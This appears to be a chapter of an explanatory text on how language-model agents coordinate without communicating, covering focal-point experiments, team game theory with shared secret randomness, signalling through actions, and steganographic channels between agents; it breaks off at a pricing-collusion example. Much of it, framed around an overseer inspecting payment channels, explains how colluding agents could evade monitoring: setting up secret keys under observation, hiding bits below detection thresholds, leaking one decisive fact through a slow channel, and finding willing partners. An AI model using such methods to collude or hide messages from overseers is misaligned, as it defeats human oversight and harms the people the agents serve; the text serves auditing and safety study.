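People often coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with a reward if they matched a partner they could not talk to. Most said heads. People trying to meet somebody in Paris without having arranged a place might think of the Eiffel Tower. Such an option is called a focal point. It stands out to everybody, and everybody can expect it to stand out to the others.

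Labelling the two buttons "heads" and "tails" does not change the players, strategies or outcomes, so the effectivity function stays the same. Yet a pair of people would succeed much more than half the time with the labels. This improvement can't be predicted from the rules because it depends on what the players find striking, which has to be tested experimentally for language models.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from an earlier study of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had 14 multiple-choice questions, and in the main condition a model won points only if it chose the same option as another model. The researchers ran each question 90 times per model, shuffling the options so that a shared habit of choosing the first would not help. To score coordination, they multiplied the chance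 that two players match by the number of options, so random guessing scores 1 and perfect matching on a five-option question scores 5.

People scored 1.85 on the Amsterdam questions and 2.18 on the Nottingham ones. Meta's large Llama models scored 2.24 and 2.50 among themselves, and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 1.92 and 2.14. A pool of seven models from three families scored about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

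Some of the failures are odd. One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Most people chose money, and they matched about 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and matched 54% of the time, slightly less than when they weren't asked to match. On another question, with four American states and Ontario, people converged on Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first in the shuffled list. When the models were prompted to choose the option most unlike the rest, nearly all of them switched to Ontario. On a question about times of the week, prompting them to answer like somebody from Nottingham raised matching to about 95%, mostly on Saturday night. But a designer who gives every agent the same hint has already done part of the coordination for them.

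Longer reasoning did not help, and sometimes hurt. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first item. When asked to choose from five years, it often chose 1978, when Nottingham Forest won the football league, while people mostly preferred 2000. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports a more extreme case from groups of ten agents trying to hit a target number. The reasoning model Qwen3 kept repeating the same reasoning, in some cases about what the other agents might be thinking. The paper calls this failure "paralysis under coordination ambiguity".

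Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players want different agreements. Two players divide five disks on a board without talking, which allows 32 different agreements. If they assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses a fifth of it. Paired with records of human play, GPT-oss-120B and its partner together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. A simple program that gave each disk to the nearer player scored higher, with a total of 66 or 76 depending on which side it played.

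### Copies and different models

Ballestero and colleagues compared copies of one model with pairs of different models. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a letter, with no list to choose from. Participants were told either to just answer, to match another player, or to avoid matching. The models answered each of 12 questions 50 times under each instruction. The table gives the share of pairs that named the same thing.

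| Pair | Just name one | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

So copies agree more often than different models, which in turn agree more often than people. Aharon and colleagues likewise found better coordination within a family of models than across families. Both studies used models from before 2026 for their main results, so the exact rates may differ for newer models.

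Much of the copies' success comes from their tendency to give the same answers anyway, which they did 58% of the time when they had no reason to match. Some of it is strategic. The models rarely named the number 1 when any number would do, but 79% of their answers were 1 when they had to match. A few models matched less often when told to match. Claude Sonnet 4 matched its copies 89% of the time when it was just answering and 79% when it was trying to match.

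The same likeness makes coordination harder when a joint strategy needs its members to do different things, such as checking different invoices. Two copies of a deterministic program given the same prompt always produce the same answer. Google's Gemma 3 came close to this, matching its copy's answer 93% of the time when told to give a different one. Making the models' output more random made them slightly better at differing and slightly worse at matching.

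The copies in these experiments also received identical prompts, whereas agents in a real system have different roles and histories. When Ballestero and colleagues gave the models personas with different ages, jobs and backgrounds, pairs of models became worse at matching and no better at differing. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself raised matching by only 1.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The copies seem to have matched mostly because they share habits, and hardly at all by reasoning that a copy would choose as they did.

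## What shared information and secret randomness are worth

Copies of a language model often make the same choices because they share habits, but an opponent can exploit this by running another copy to predict those choices. Agents facing such an opponent have to match each other while staying unpredictable to everyone else, which requires either information about what the opponent will do or shared randomness that the opponent cannot see. A small game shows how much each one helps.

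Two teammates and an opponent each pick one of two doors, and the team wins only if all three pick the same door. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) presents this game with pennies, and the team wins if all three show the same side. An overseer who can inspect only one of two payment channels each day is playing this game against two agents that must both use the same channel to move money. The overseer's door is the channel they don't inspect.

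The effectivity function shows only whether the two agents can guarantee an uninspected transfer, so it is the same whether they never avoid inspection or avoid it half the time.

### The two-door game

The team's guaranteed chance of winning is its chance against an opponent who knows how the team makes its choices but cannot see the results of its secret coin flips.

With a fixed plan, such as "both pick door 1", the guaranteed chance is 0, because the opponent can pick door 2. Tossing a coin doesn't help if the opponent sees the result before choosing.

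Now give each teammate a private coin. Teammate 1 picks door 1 with probability x and teammate 2 picks it with probability y, independently. The team wins with probability xy if the opponent picks door 1 and (1 − x)(1 − y) if the opponent picks door 2. The opponent picks whichever door is worse for the team, so the guaranteed chance is

min{ xy, (1 − x)(1 − y) }

Two fair coins make both numbers 1/4. To prove that no other coins do better, Farina labels the doors so that xy is the smaller number, which means that x + y ≤ 1. Then y is at most 1 − x, so xy is at most x(1 − x), which never exceeds 1/4.

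If the teammates share one secret fair coin, they always pick the same door, and the opponent's choice matches it half the time. No team can guarantee more than 1/2 without information about the opponent's choice, because an opponent who tosses a fair coin will pick a different door from any given teammate half the time.

If both teammates see the opponent's door before they choose, they always win. If only one sees it and cannot tell the other, the informed teammate always picks correctly but the other can only guess, so the team's guaranteed chance of winning is 1/2.

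| What the team has | Guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|
| A fixed plan, or a coin the opponent can see | 0 |
| Two separate secret coins | 1/4 |
| One shared secret coin | 1/2 |
| One member sees the opponent's choice but cannot pass it on | 1/2 |
| Both members see the opponent's choice | 1 |

Shared randomness matters only against an opponent who learns. Suppose the overseer chooses a channel by tossing a fair coin every morning and never looks at the agents' record. Agents that always use the red channel then get through half the time, as often as agents with a shared secret coin. To push the agents that always use red below half, the overseer has to work out how they choose and adjust its own choices in response.

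Farina uses the same fact to show that von Neumann's minimax theorem fails for teams with separate coins. A team that must choose its probabilities first can guarantee only a 1/4 chance of winning, but if the opponent must choose first, the team always has a reply that wins at least half the time. This is the gap between alpha- and beta-effectiveness, expressed in probabilities. With a shared coin, both chances are 1/2, because the team then acts as a single player and the theorem applies.

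### A limited supply of secret bits

Real agents might have a shared secret only some of the time. Suppose they receive a secret bit, a 0 or 1 with equal chances, in a fraction r of the rounds. They use it to choose the door when they have it and toss separate coins when they don't. Their average chance of winning is then at least

r × 1/2 + (1 − r) × 1/4 = 1/4 + r/4

Sharing a secret random bit in one round out of five raises the teammates' guaranteed win rate from 25% to 30%, and sharing one in every round raises it to 50%. The opponent gains nothing from knowing which rounds have a bit, provided the bit itself stays secret. The teammates don't need to check that they both received the bit. If one follows it and the other misses it and tosses a coin, their choices are still independent and fair, so they win a quarter of the time.

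A shared coin that the opponent can read is worse for a team than no shared coin. Suppose the opponent reads the bit in a fraction q of the rounds, and the team uses the bit in every round because it can't tell which ones have leaked. The team loses whenever the opponent has read the bit, so its guaranteed chance of winning is (1 − q)/2. Once q exceeds 1/2, the team would do better with separate coins. An overseer who can read all of the agents' shared randomness should therefore leave its source running, because shutting it down would raise the agents' success rate from 0 to 1/4 if they fell back on separate coins.

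The teammates don't have to communicate just before they play. Farina describes a team that writes out several complete plans in advance, seals each in an envelope, and draws one at random when the game starts. If the members can't meet for the draw, each can feed the time from a common clock into the same random number generator and get the same envelope. An opponent who knows the time and the generator can do this too, so the members also need to feed in a secret number. If the generator is good, one secret number is enough for a very long series of games, because an opponent without it cannot in practice predict the output. Two agents can agree on that number even through messages that the overseer reads. In the key exchange that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976, each party combines the other's visible message with a private number of its own. Both get the same result,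 and an observer who knows the method but neither private number cannot in practice work it out. For software agents, the realistic values of r are therefore close to 0 or close to 1, depending on whether they have ever set up a shared secret.

### More teammates and more doors

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the general version of this problem. A team of any size shares one payoff, which an adversary tries to minimise. The members can decide in advance how each will randomise, but they must randomise independently. A team-maxmin equilibrium consists of the separate odds that guarantee the team the highest average payoff, and a best response by the adversary. In the two-door game, every player tosses a fair coin. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, proved that such equilibria exist in a wider class of games, including some with infinitely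 many strategies.

Team-maxmin equilibria are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They are the best Nash equilibria for the team, and others can be much worse. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with the payoffs of the two-door game. If the opponent always picks door 1 and both teammates always pick door 2, the team always loses, yet neither teammate can help by switching alone. So even teammates with identical goals can get 0 instead of 1/4 if they haven't agreed on the odds of picking each door.

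Basilico and colleagues call the ratio between what a team can guarantee with shared randomness and what it can guarantee without it the price of uncorrelation. In the two-door game this is 1/2 divided by 1/4, or 2. They proved that with n players, counting the opponent, and m actions each, the ratio never exceeds

m^(n−2)

and that some games reach it. They assume payoffs between 0 and 1.

The ratio can be this large in a version of the two-door game with m doors and n − 1 teammates, who win only if they all pick the opponent's door. With a shared secret draw, they all pick the same random door and win with probability 1/m. With separate draws, each picks a door uniformly at random, and they win with probability 1/m^(n−1). Favoring some doors would lower their chance of winning, because the opponent would choose the door they were least likely to all pick. The ratio is therefore m^(n−2).

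The proof that the ratio is never larger shows how to imitate a shared draw with separate ones. Let p(a) be the probability that the team's best correlated strategy gives to a joint action a. Teammate 1 plays each of its own actions as often as under that strategy. Each of the other n − 2 teammates picks uniformly at random from the actions it sometimes uses under that strategy, of which there are at most m. Teammate 1 plays its part of a with probability at least p(a), and each of the others plays its part with probability at least 1/m, so they play a together with probability at least p(a)/m^(n−2). Because this holds for every joint action and payoffs are never negative, the team gets at least the original guarantee divided by m^(n−2), whatever the opponent does.

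The table gives the values for the game in which everybody must pick the same door.

| Teammates | Doors | With a shared secret draw | With separate draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/32 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 1/10 | 1/100,000 | 10,000 |

If teammates share a draw, adding more of them doesn't reduce their chance of winning; otherwise, each added teammate divides that chance by the number of doors. Large ratios can mislead, though. With ten doors, five teammates win 10,000 times as often with a shared draw, but still only one time in ten. How much an auditor should care depends on how much harm a single success does. If the agents need to get only one payment through and can try every day, a shared draw takes them from one success in 100,000 days to one in ten,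 which is enough to make a safe system useless.

In most games, teams lose far less from a lack of correlation. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games of each size with random payoffs and found average ratios close to 1 even with five players. For three players, the ratio levelled off at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. A possible reason is that the bound depends on how many actions each member uses in the best correlated strategy, and a team that does well with one or two actions per member has little to coordinate. An exception was a class of games based on price competition between firms, where correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

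Orzech and Rinard (2023), in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, found another case where the loss from lacking shared randomness is mild. A team has to cross a road network while interceptors raise the cost of some of the roads. Suppose there are ten separate routes and five agents, and each route used adds to the team's cost once, however many agents take it. Agents with shared randomness all take the same random route. Agents without it choose independently and use 10 × (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 4.1, routes on average, so their cost is about 4.1 times as high. The general bound for five agents and ten routes is a factor of 10,000. Orzech and Rinard attribute the difference to the fact that the interceptors can slow the agents down but not stop them.

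So an auditor mainly needs to know whether one mismatch ruins the whole attempt. A payment rule resembles the game in the table if it releases money only when five agents submit to the same channel and an overseer can block the payment outright. A task is closer to the road network if agents that fail to match only waste some effort.

### Talking during play, beforehand or never

In a game with several steps, team members may learn things during play, and it matters whether they can share them. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, compare teams that can talk privately before and during play, teams that can talk only beforehand, and teams that can never talk. Colluding poker players who agree on tactics before sitting down are a standard example of talking only beforehand. Farina points out that a team that can talk privately throughout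 is in effect a single player.

Celli and Gatti distinguish the three by adding a teammate they call a spy, who sees what the opponent does but has no move of its own. In the two-door game with a spy, the opponent picks a door, the spy sees which one, and the two original teammates then pick without seeing it. If the spy can talk to them during the game, they always win. If the team can talk only beforehand, the spy is useless, but the other two can share a secret coin and win half the time. If they can never talk, they have separate coins and win a quarter of the time. With ten doors, the win rates are 1, 1/10 and 1/100.

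The losses can become very large as games get longer. Celli and Gatti give an example with 1,024 possible endings in which a team that can talk throughout does 512 times better than a team that never talks. In another game of the same size, a team that can talk throughout does 32 times better than one that talks only beforehand. But if every player sees every move, talking adds nothing, because nobody has anything to report and the team doesn't need to randomise. In randomly generated games, Celli and Gatti again found extremely small losses.

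Private talk also makes the best plan easier to find. For teams that can talk throughout, Celli and Gatti give a method with a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game. They show that finding the best plan is computationally hard for the other two kinds of team. The figures for teams that never talk are based on the assumption that each member already chooses its actions with the odds that are best for the whole team, and agents that cannot communicate are the least likely to manage this.

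All these results require the agents to communicate privately. Orzech and Rinard suggest treating agents as uncorrelated if the interceptors can overhear them. That fits agents that announce their coin tosses in plain words to an overseer who reads every message before choosing a channel. But agents that have set up a secret number, by key exchange or otherwise, still share secret randomness even if the overseer reads everything they send. Agents may also hide a message inside ordinary-looking text.

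### Signalling through actions

Agents that cannot send messages may still be able to communicate through actions the others can see. But these actions also affect the team's payoff, so choosing one to send a message can lower that payoff. In *Online Matching Pennies*, Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman (2003) worked out how much a team can gain from communicating this way in a simple game.

A fair coin produces a long sequence of 0s and 1s. In each round, two players guess the next digit at the same time, and they score a point only if both are right. One of them, the forecaster, knows the whole sequence before the game starts. The partner knows only the digits and guesses of past rounds. The two can agree on a code before the forecaster sees the sequence, but after that they can communicate only through their guesses.

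If the forecaster always guesses correctly, the partner learns nothing, and the two players score in half the rounds. They do better if the forecaster sometimes guesses wrong on purpose. *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes a simple code that groups the rounds in pairs. In the first round of each pair, the forecaster ignores the current digit and guesses the second digit of the next pair. The partner then guesses that digit in both rounds of the next pair. The players always score in the second round of a pair and score by luck a quarter of the time in the first, for 62.5% overall.

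A better code uses blocks of three rounds. Before each block, the forecaster signals which digit will come up most often in it, and the partner guesses that digit all three times. Three blocks out of four contain one odd digit, such as the 1 in 0, 1, 0. The partner is going to get that round wrong anyway, so the forecaster can use its own guess there to signal the majority digit of the next block, at no cost. The partner can tell afterwards which guess was the signal, because it has seen where the odd digit fell. In the remaining quarter of blocks, all three digits are the same. The forecaster then has to use the third guess as the signal, which costs the team a point half the time. The average is

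3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 2.5/3 = 17/24

or about 70.8%.

Longer and more elaborate codes do better still, up to a limit. Gossner, Hernández and Neyman (2006), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, developed the general theory of repeated games in which an informed player gives up some payoff to communicate. Wittur (2018), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, explains the theory's main condition, that the partner cannot use more information than the forecaster sends. The limit for the guessing game follows from this condition.

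Write H for uncertainty measured in bits, so that a fair coin toss has one bit and a certain outcome has none. The partner's guess contains 1 − H(digit, given the partner's guess) bits about the digit. The forecaster's guess can carry a message only to the extent that it is still uncertain to somebody who knows the digit and the partner's guess. The condition is therefore

1 − H(digit | partner's guess) ≤ H(forecaster's guess | digit, partner's guess)

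Moving the first uncertainty to the other side and adding the two gives an equivalent condition. For somebody who knows the partner's guess, the digit and the forecaster's guess together must contain at least one bit of uncertainty. These two have four possible combinations. In one of them everybody matches, and the team scores. Call its probability v. The other three are failures and share the remaining 1 − v. The uncertainty is greatest when the three failures are equally likely, and it is then H(v) + (1 − v) log₂ 3, where H(v) = −v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v). Above v = 1/4 this falls as v rises, so the highest possible success rate solves

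H(v) + (1 − v) log₂ 3 = 1

The solution is about 0.8107. Finch gives the same value and the same equation, written in natural logarithms. He adds that players can get as close to this value as they like by using suitable codes. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (2011) notes that such codes draw on techniques for correcting transmission errors.

The equation also gives the forecaster's best rate of deliberate error. Only the forecaster is wrong in about 6.3% of rounds, only the partner is wrong in another 6.3%, and both are wrong in another 6.3%. So the forecaster, who knows every digit in advance, guesses wrong in about one round in eight. In return, the partner receives about 0.45 bits per round, enough to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%.

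Signalling also helps when each player knows half of the answer. In another game that Finch describes, a four-sided coin decides each round. One player knows in advance whether each result will be odd, and the other knows whether it will be at most 2. Their combined information would identify the result, but each player alone can only narrow it to two possibilities. Without signalling, they can succeed in 50% of rounds by agreeing to bet only on 1, which is both odd and at most 2, or 4, which is neither. Signalling through their guesses raises the best rate to about 73%.

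These limits apply to the payment channels if the overseer schedules inspections in advance. Suppose the overseer has tossed a coin for each day of the year to decide which channel to inspect, and one of the two agents has found the timetable. The overseer blocks all messages between the agents, but they can see each other's past transfers and the past inspections. If they have agreed on a code, they can move money on up to about 81% of days, compared with 50% if the informed agent simply follows the timetable. An investigator might misread the log, since some of the informed agent's failed transfers are coded messages to the other agent. If the overseer instead tosses the coin each morning, there is no timetable to find, and the agents can move money on at most 50% of days.

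The forecaster can signal openly because the sequence doesn't react. But an overseer who understands the code could read the signals one agent sends its partner and change the day's inspection, unless the agents encrypted the signals with a shared secret number.

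## Hidden channels between language-model agents

An overseer who reads every message can suspend any agents that send encrypted text, so agents that want to share a secret have to conceal that they are sharing one. A covert channel is a way of passing information that the system's designers did not intend or cannot see. Most research on covert channels between language models concerns steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content.

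Suppose the two agents that must both use whichever payment channel the overseer isn't inspecting also have a hidden channel, through which agent 1 can send agent 2 one bit a day, meaning "red" or "blue". The bit settles which joint strategy they play. If agent 1 chose the colour by tossing a coin, the agents also share a random result that the overseer doesn't know. If agent 1 has found out which payment channel the overseer will inspect, agent 2 can learn this from the bit. A hidden channel can therefore supply agreement, shared randomness and information, but it gives agent 2 no reason to want the money moved and doesn't stop agent 2 from taking the message to the overseer.

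### The prisoners' problem

Simmons (1984), in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, posed the problem as a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a warden, who reads everything. If the warden finds a code or any encrypted text, both prisoners go into solitary confinement, so their messages must carry the plan while looking innocent to the warden. Simmons takes for granted that both want to escape and that neither will inform on the other.

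The solution used the extra authentication digits that let a recipient check that nobody has forged a message. As Simmons recalls in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners can hide a message in some of these digits without changing the visible text, but each hidden bit leaves one fewer bit for authentication. If each message carries 20 bits of authentication, a forger who guesses them succeeds about once in a million tries. If the prisoners use 10 of those bits for a hidden message, only 10 remain for checking, and a guess succeeds once in 1,024 tries. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel would be as hard for the warden as breaking the underlying cipher.

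### How hidden text differs from ordinary text

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test between two hypotheses: either the sender is writing ordinary messages, or the messages contain something hidden. Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary sender writes message x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between the two, a kind of statistical distance:

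D = Σ P(x) log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

If D is zero, innocent and guilty senders produce messages with identical statistics, and no test on the messages can do better than guessing. If D is small, every test is weak. For example, an overseer who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of guilty senders.

Suppose ordinary messages come in two forms, A and B, and 90% of them are A. Agents that use the choice of form to carry one secret random bit per message will send A only half the time, which gives a distance of about 0.53 bits per message. Distances add up over independent messages, so after ten messages the distance is 5.3 bits, and the share of guilty senders that the overseer is bound to miss falls to 2.5%. If ordinary messages were evenly split between A and B, the distance would be zero however many messages the agents sent. Agents therefore need variety in ordinary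 messages to hide secret ones, and ordinary language varies a great deal.

The agents can also send hidden bits more slowly. If only one message in ten carries a bit, 86% of messages have form A, and the distance falls to about 0.01 bits per message. This cuts the rate by a factor of 10 but the distance by a factor of about 50. Sending ten hidden bits now takes 100 messages, but the total distance is only about 1 bit, and the overseer will miss at least 48% of such senders. A limit on the number of messages therefore helps the overseer, because agents with only ten messages must either send fewer hidden bits or become easier to detect.

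*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this trade-off to agents that belong to different companies and meet on a shared platform. No company can look inside another's models, so a detector has to work from messages, tool calls and timing. In Ghanem's model, the agents choose the code that carries hidden bits at the highest rate while keeping the distance below some limit. He argues that below some rate, no such detector can do better than chance, but he has not yet measured that rate for real agents.

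### Why a slow channel can still do harm

Engineers have long limited a channel's rate when they cannot close it. The idea goes back to the confinement problem, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson posed in 1973. In one example, a customer gives confidential data to a service program, which sends a bill that the program's owner also sees. The program could encode some of the data in the amount of the bill. Lampson advised removing such channels where possible and otherwise reducing their capacity as far as the job allows.

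Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that reducing a hidden channel's capacity limits how much can leak but may not limit the harm. A program with no goals of its own has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record first, but an agent that reasons about what its partner can use may devote the whole capacity to a single yes-or-no fact. Suppose a customer's record contains 10,000 bits and the channel carries one bit a month. Leaking the whole record would take more than 800 years, but leaking whether the customer is likely to default on a loan would take a month. The agents don't have to discuss which fact to send if the same one stands out to both.

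By this argument, an auditor can infer a limit on harm from a limit on capacity only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties share too little to settle on the same damaging fact, or the capacity is smaller than the uncertainty in that fact. That uncertainty can be very small. If 1% of customers have a certain diagnosis, the answer for any one customer contains only about 0.08 bits on average. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary limits still work when harm is spread over many bits, as it would be if the agents had to pass on an entire customer list. They also work when two agents need to agree on a long and detailed plan, unless the agents settled most of it beforehand.

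The note is a theoretical argument. It cites experiments that support individual premises, such as the claim that language models can converge on the same conventions, but none measures the harm a slow channel causes. Schroeder de Witt concludes that where nobody can limit the agents' reasoning or what they have in common, the customer's protection depends on the agents' goals or, in terms of the five conditions, on whether they are willing.

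### Measuring hidden content by its use

To use Cachin's distance, the overseer must know what ordinary text looks like. There is no agreed sample of ordinary text for the reasoning that a language model writes out, because collecting one would require already knowing which samples hide nothing. Odd wording is also weak evidence of hidden content, since it can be a harmless product of training, and text that hides something can look normal.

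Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, look at what readers can do with a text. They compare the intended reader with a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the text, and each reader's gain is the improvement in its best achievable score. The steganographic gap is the difference between the gains:

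gap = reader's gain − sentinel's gain

normalised gap = gap ÷ reader's gain

Suppose the text raises the reader's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points, and the normalised gap, which is the gap divided by the reader's gain, is 0.75. The measure can detect hidden content even when D is zero, as long as the content changes what the reader does. It also gives more weight to a single decisive bit than to a long hidden message that nobody can use, which suits the problem Schroeder de Witt describes.

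Anwar and colleagues judged that current models had only early steganographic abilities, so they created hidden content artificially. First they disguised a growing share of the words in a text before showing it to the sentinel, while the reader saw the original. With a sentinel as capable as the reader, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. With a much smaller sentinel, the gap was sometimes negative, because the weaker model needed the text more and so gained more from it.

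In a second experiment, models learned to reason in codewords on a task that required tracking a coin. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had never learned any codewords, 0.29 when it had learned some of them, and about 0 when the two models were identical. In a third experiment, a model learned to write its reasoning in a cipher, and the gap grew with the amount of training. Sentinels from the same family as the trained model could read more of the cipher than newer models could, possibly because related models share habits.

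An overseer can narrow the gap. Sentinels with more time to reason about a text worked out the codewords more often. Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite texts so that the sentinel gained as much as possible from them without changing the reader's answers, which nearly eliminated the gap.

The same text can have a gap of almost 0 for one task and a large gap for another. In one test, the disguise left numbers untouched, so the sentinel could still use the text to solve arithmetic problems. But it could no longer detect whether the writer had mentioned being under evaluation. An auditor who tests the wrong task will miss the hidden content. Anwar and colleagues propose testing one task for each harm the auditor is worried about.

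The paper lists several other limits. The auditor must be able to intercept the text, show it to both models, and observe what they would do without letting them do it. An agent that stores a hidden instruction and acts on it months later would pass the test, and one that recognises the test and deliberately does badly might also pass. A positive gap may only mean that the sentinel is less capable than the reader, which the auditor can check by trying stronger sentinels. The evidence is also limited for groups of agents, because the same model wrote and read the text in all these experiments. They therefore concern a model that hides its reasoning from an overseer, and no second agent had to learn the code.

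### Agreeing on a code

Two agents that want to exchange hidden messages must first agree on a code. According to *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024), the sender and receiver need the same set of possible messages, the same rule for turning a message into text, and the same rule for recovering it. If their common knowledge already determines one choice for each, they can start at once. Otherwise, they face the two-button problem, with codes in place of buttons. A hidden channel can therefore help agents agree on a plan only after they have agreed on a code without it.

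Agents may be able to exchange hidden messages without first sharing a secret key. Schroeder de Witt cites cryptographic work in which this is possible, provided the text the parties exchange is varied enough. Both agents must still use the same method. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that agents choosing independently often picked the same broad family of methods but rarely matched completely. A complete match is much harder because every detail has to be the same. For example, if two agents agree on each of six independent details with probability 0.8, they agree on all six only 26% of the time.

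How much this protects an overseer depends on whether the agents can try again. *Despite Instructions* (2026) examines agents that interact repeatedly under fixed instructions, with a receiver that never sees the value it has to recover. It reports that some models came to share a code through experience, while with another model the receiver performed near chance. Agents that meet only once can't learn a code this way. Agents that already have a working code can use it to agree on a better one, so the overseer's best chance to intervene is probably at the start.

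### From early demonstrations to frontier models

Motwani and colleagues were the first to systematically study secret collusion between frontier language models. They tested the abilities that different kinds of steganography require, and found that models had limited skill overall but that GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes this work as showing that models with no training in steganography exchanged hidden messages under overseers as capable as themselves, and that they succeeded more often when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. An auditor who tests each model separately would miss the advantage that this shared knowledge gives the pair.

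These results are dated, since GPT-4 is from 2023. Research in 2025 showed that explicit instructions weren't necessary. Ghanem credits Mathew and colleagues with showing that hidden collusion can emerge when designers specify training rewards badly. The 2026 work on repeated interaction showed that training wasn't necessary either, because the agents developed their codes while working. The results still vary a great deal between models, so an auditor can't assume that two agents share a code just because another pair did, but can no longer safely assume that they are unable to share one.

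### Finding a willing partner

Secrecy can make an agent more willing to collude if the risk of punishment was deterring it. Motwani and colleagues describe an agent's objective as the sum of a main goal, such as making money for a client, and conditions on how it pursues that goal. Suppose honest work is worth 10 to each agent, collusion is worth 15, and the penalty for getting caught is 8. If the overseer is certain to detect collusion, it is worth only 7, so the agents stay honest. If secrecy lowers the probability of detection to q, collusion is worth 15 − 8q on average, which is more than honest work whenever q is below 62.5%. Raising the penalty to 50 lowers that threshold to 10%.

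This applies only to agents that gain from colluding and care about the penalty only as a loss. An agent that objects to paying a fake supplier will object just as much when nobody is watching.

An agent that wants to collude also has to find out which other agents are willing. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly chose the colluding pair or the channel in advance. In real use, if only one of nine other agents would collude, an agent that openly asks one at random has an 8 in 9 chance of asking one that may report it. The paper tests whether willing agents can find each other during an ordinary group task, on a channel that every agent and a monitor can read. Some frontier models recognised a partner substantially more often than chance.

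Overseers can exploit an agent's doubt about its partners by posing as a willing colleague. Schroeder de Witt warns that this tactic will stop working once agents can authenticate their hidden messages, because the overseer can no longer pass as one of them. But authentication doesn't prove that the sender is loyal, and a genuine colleague can still report to the overseer.

Agents that adopt a secret channel may use it heavily. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 1,869 secret messages from 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing game. Every type of collusive content the researchers looked for appeared in every game. The agents named players outside their alliance as targets and described their bonds with partners as "unbreakable". But these agents had already chosen to adopt the channel, so their messages can't show that having a channel makes an agent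 willing to collude. Secrecy also doesn't make a promise more binding. If anything, it leaves a cheated partner with fewer options, since the partner can't complain to the overseer without exposing itself.

### Collusion in plain sight

Agents can also work together against somebody's interests without hiding content. In their last experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, every English applicant was rejected and every Welsh one accepted, and the researchers penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to write about English applicants in a negative tone and Welsh ones in a positive tone. This carried the unfair rule from the summary to the decision in text that an overseer could read. The steganographic gap was not positive, because an untrained model could predict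 the decisions from the summaries just as well, with about 88% accuracy.

Colluding agents may not need to say anything false. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes agents that collude through public messages, using truthful pieces of evidence to lead a victim to a false conclusion. For example, two purchasing agents might each report accurate facts in a supplier's favour while neither mentions its late deliveries. A fact-checker would find no errors, and the steganographic gap would be close to zero because the messages contain no hidden code. To find the omission, an overseer has to compare what the agents reported with what they knew.

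Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that individually authorised actions can combine to cause harm. After reviewing 116 papers from 2021 to April 2026, Chu lists collusion between agents among the threats that researchers have severely neglected.

An overseer can also miss collusion in plain text by not looking in the right place, as with the unsanctioned but readable message board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026. Some collusion needs no messages. Motwani and colleagues cite work by Calvano and others in which simple learning programs came to collude without an explicit channel of communication. If such programs set prices for competing shops, blocking every message between them would not be enough to make them compete.

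## Keeping members to the agreement

Agents A and B set prices for competing shops, and each chooses a high or a low price every week. An agent that undercuts the other takes most of the customers. The table gives the week's earnings, with agent A's first.

| | B sets a high price | B sets a low price |
|---|---|---|
| A sets a high price | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A sets a low price | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

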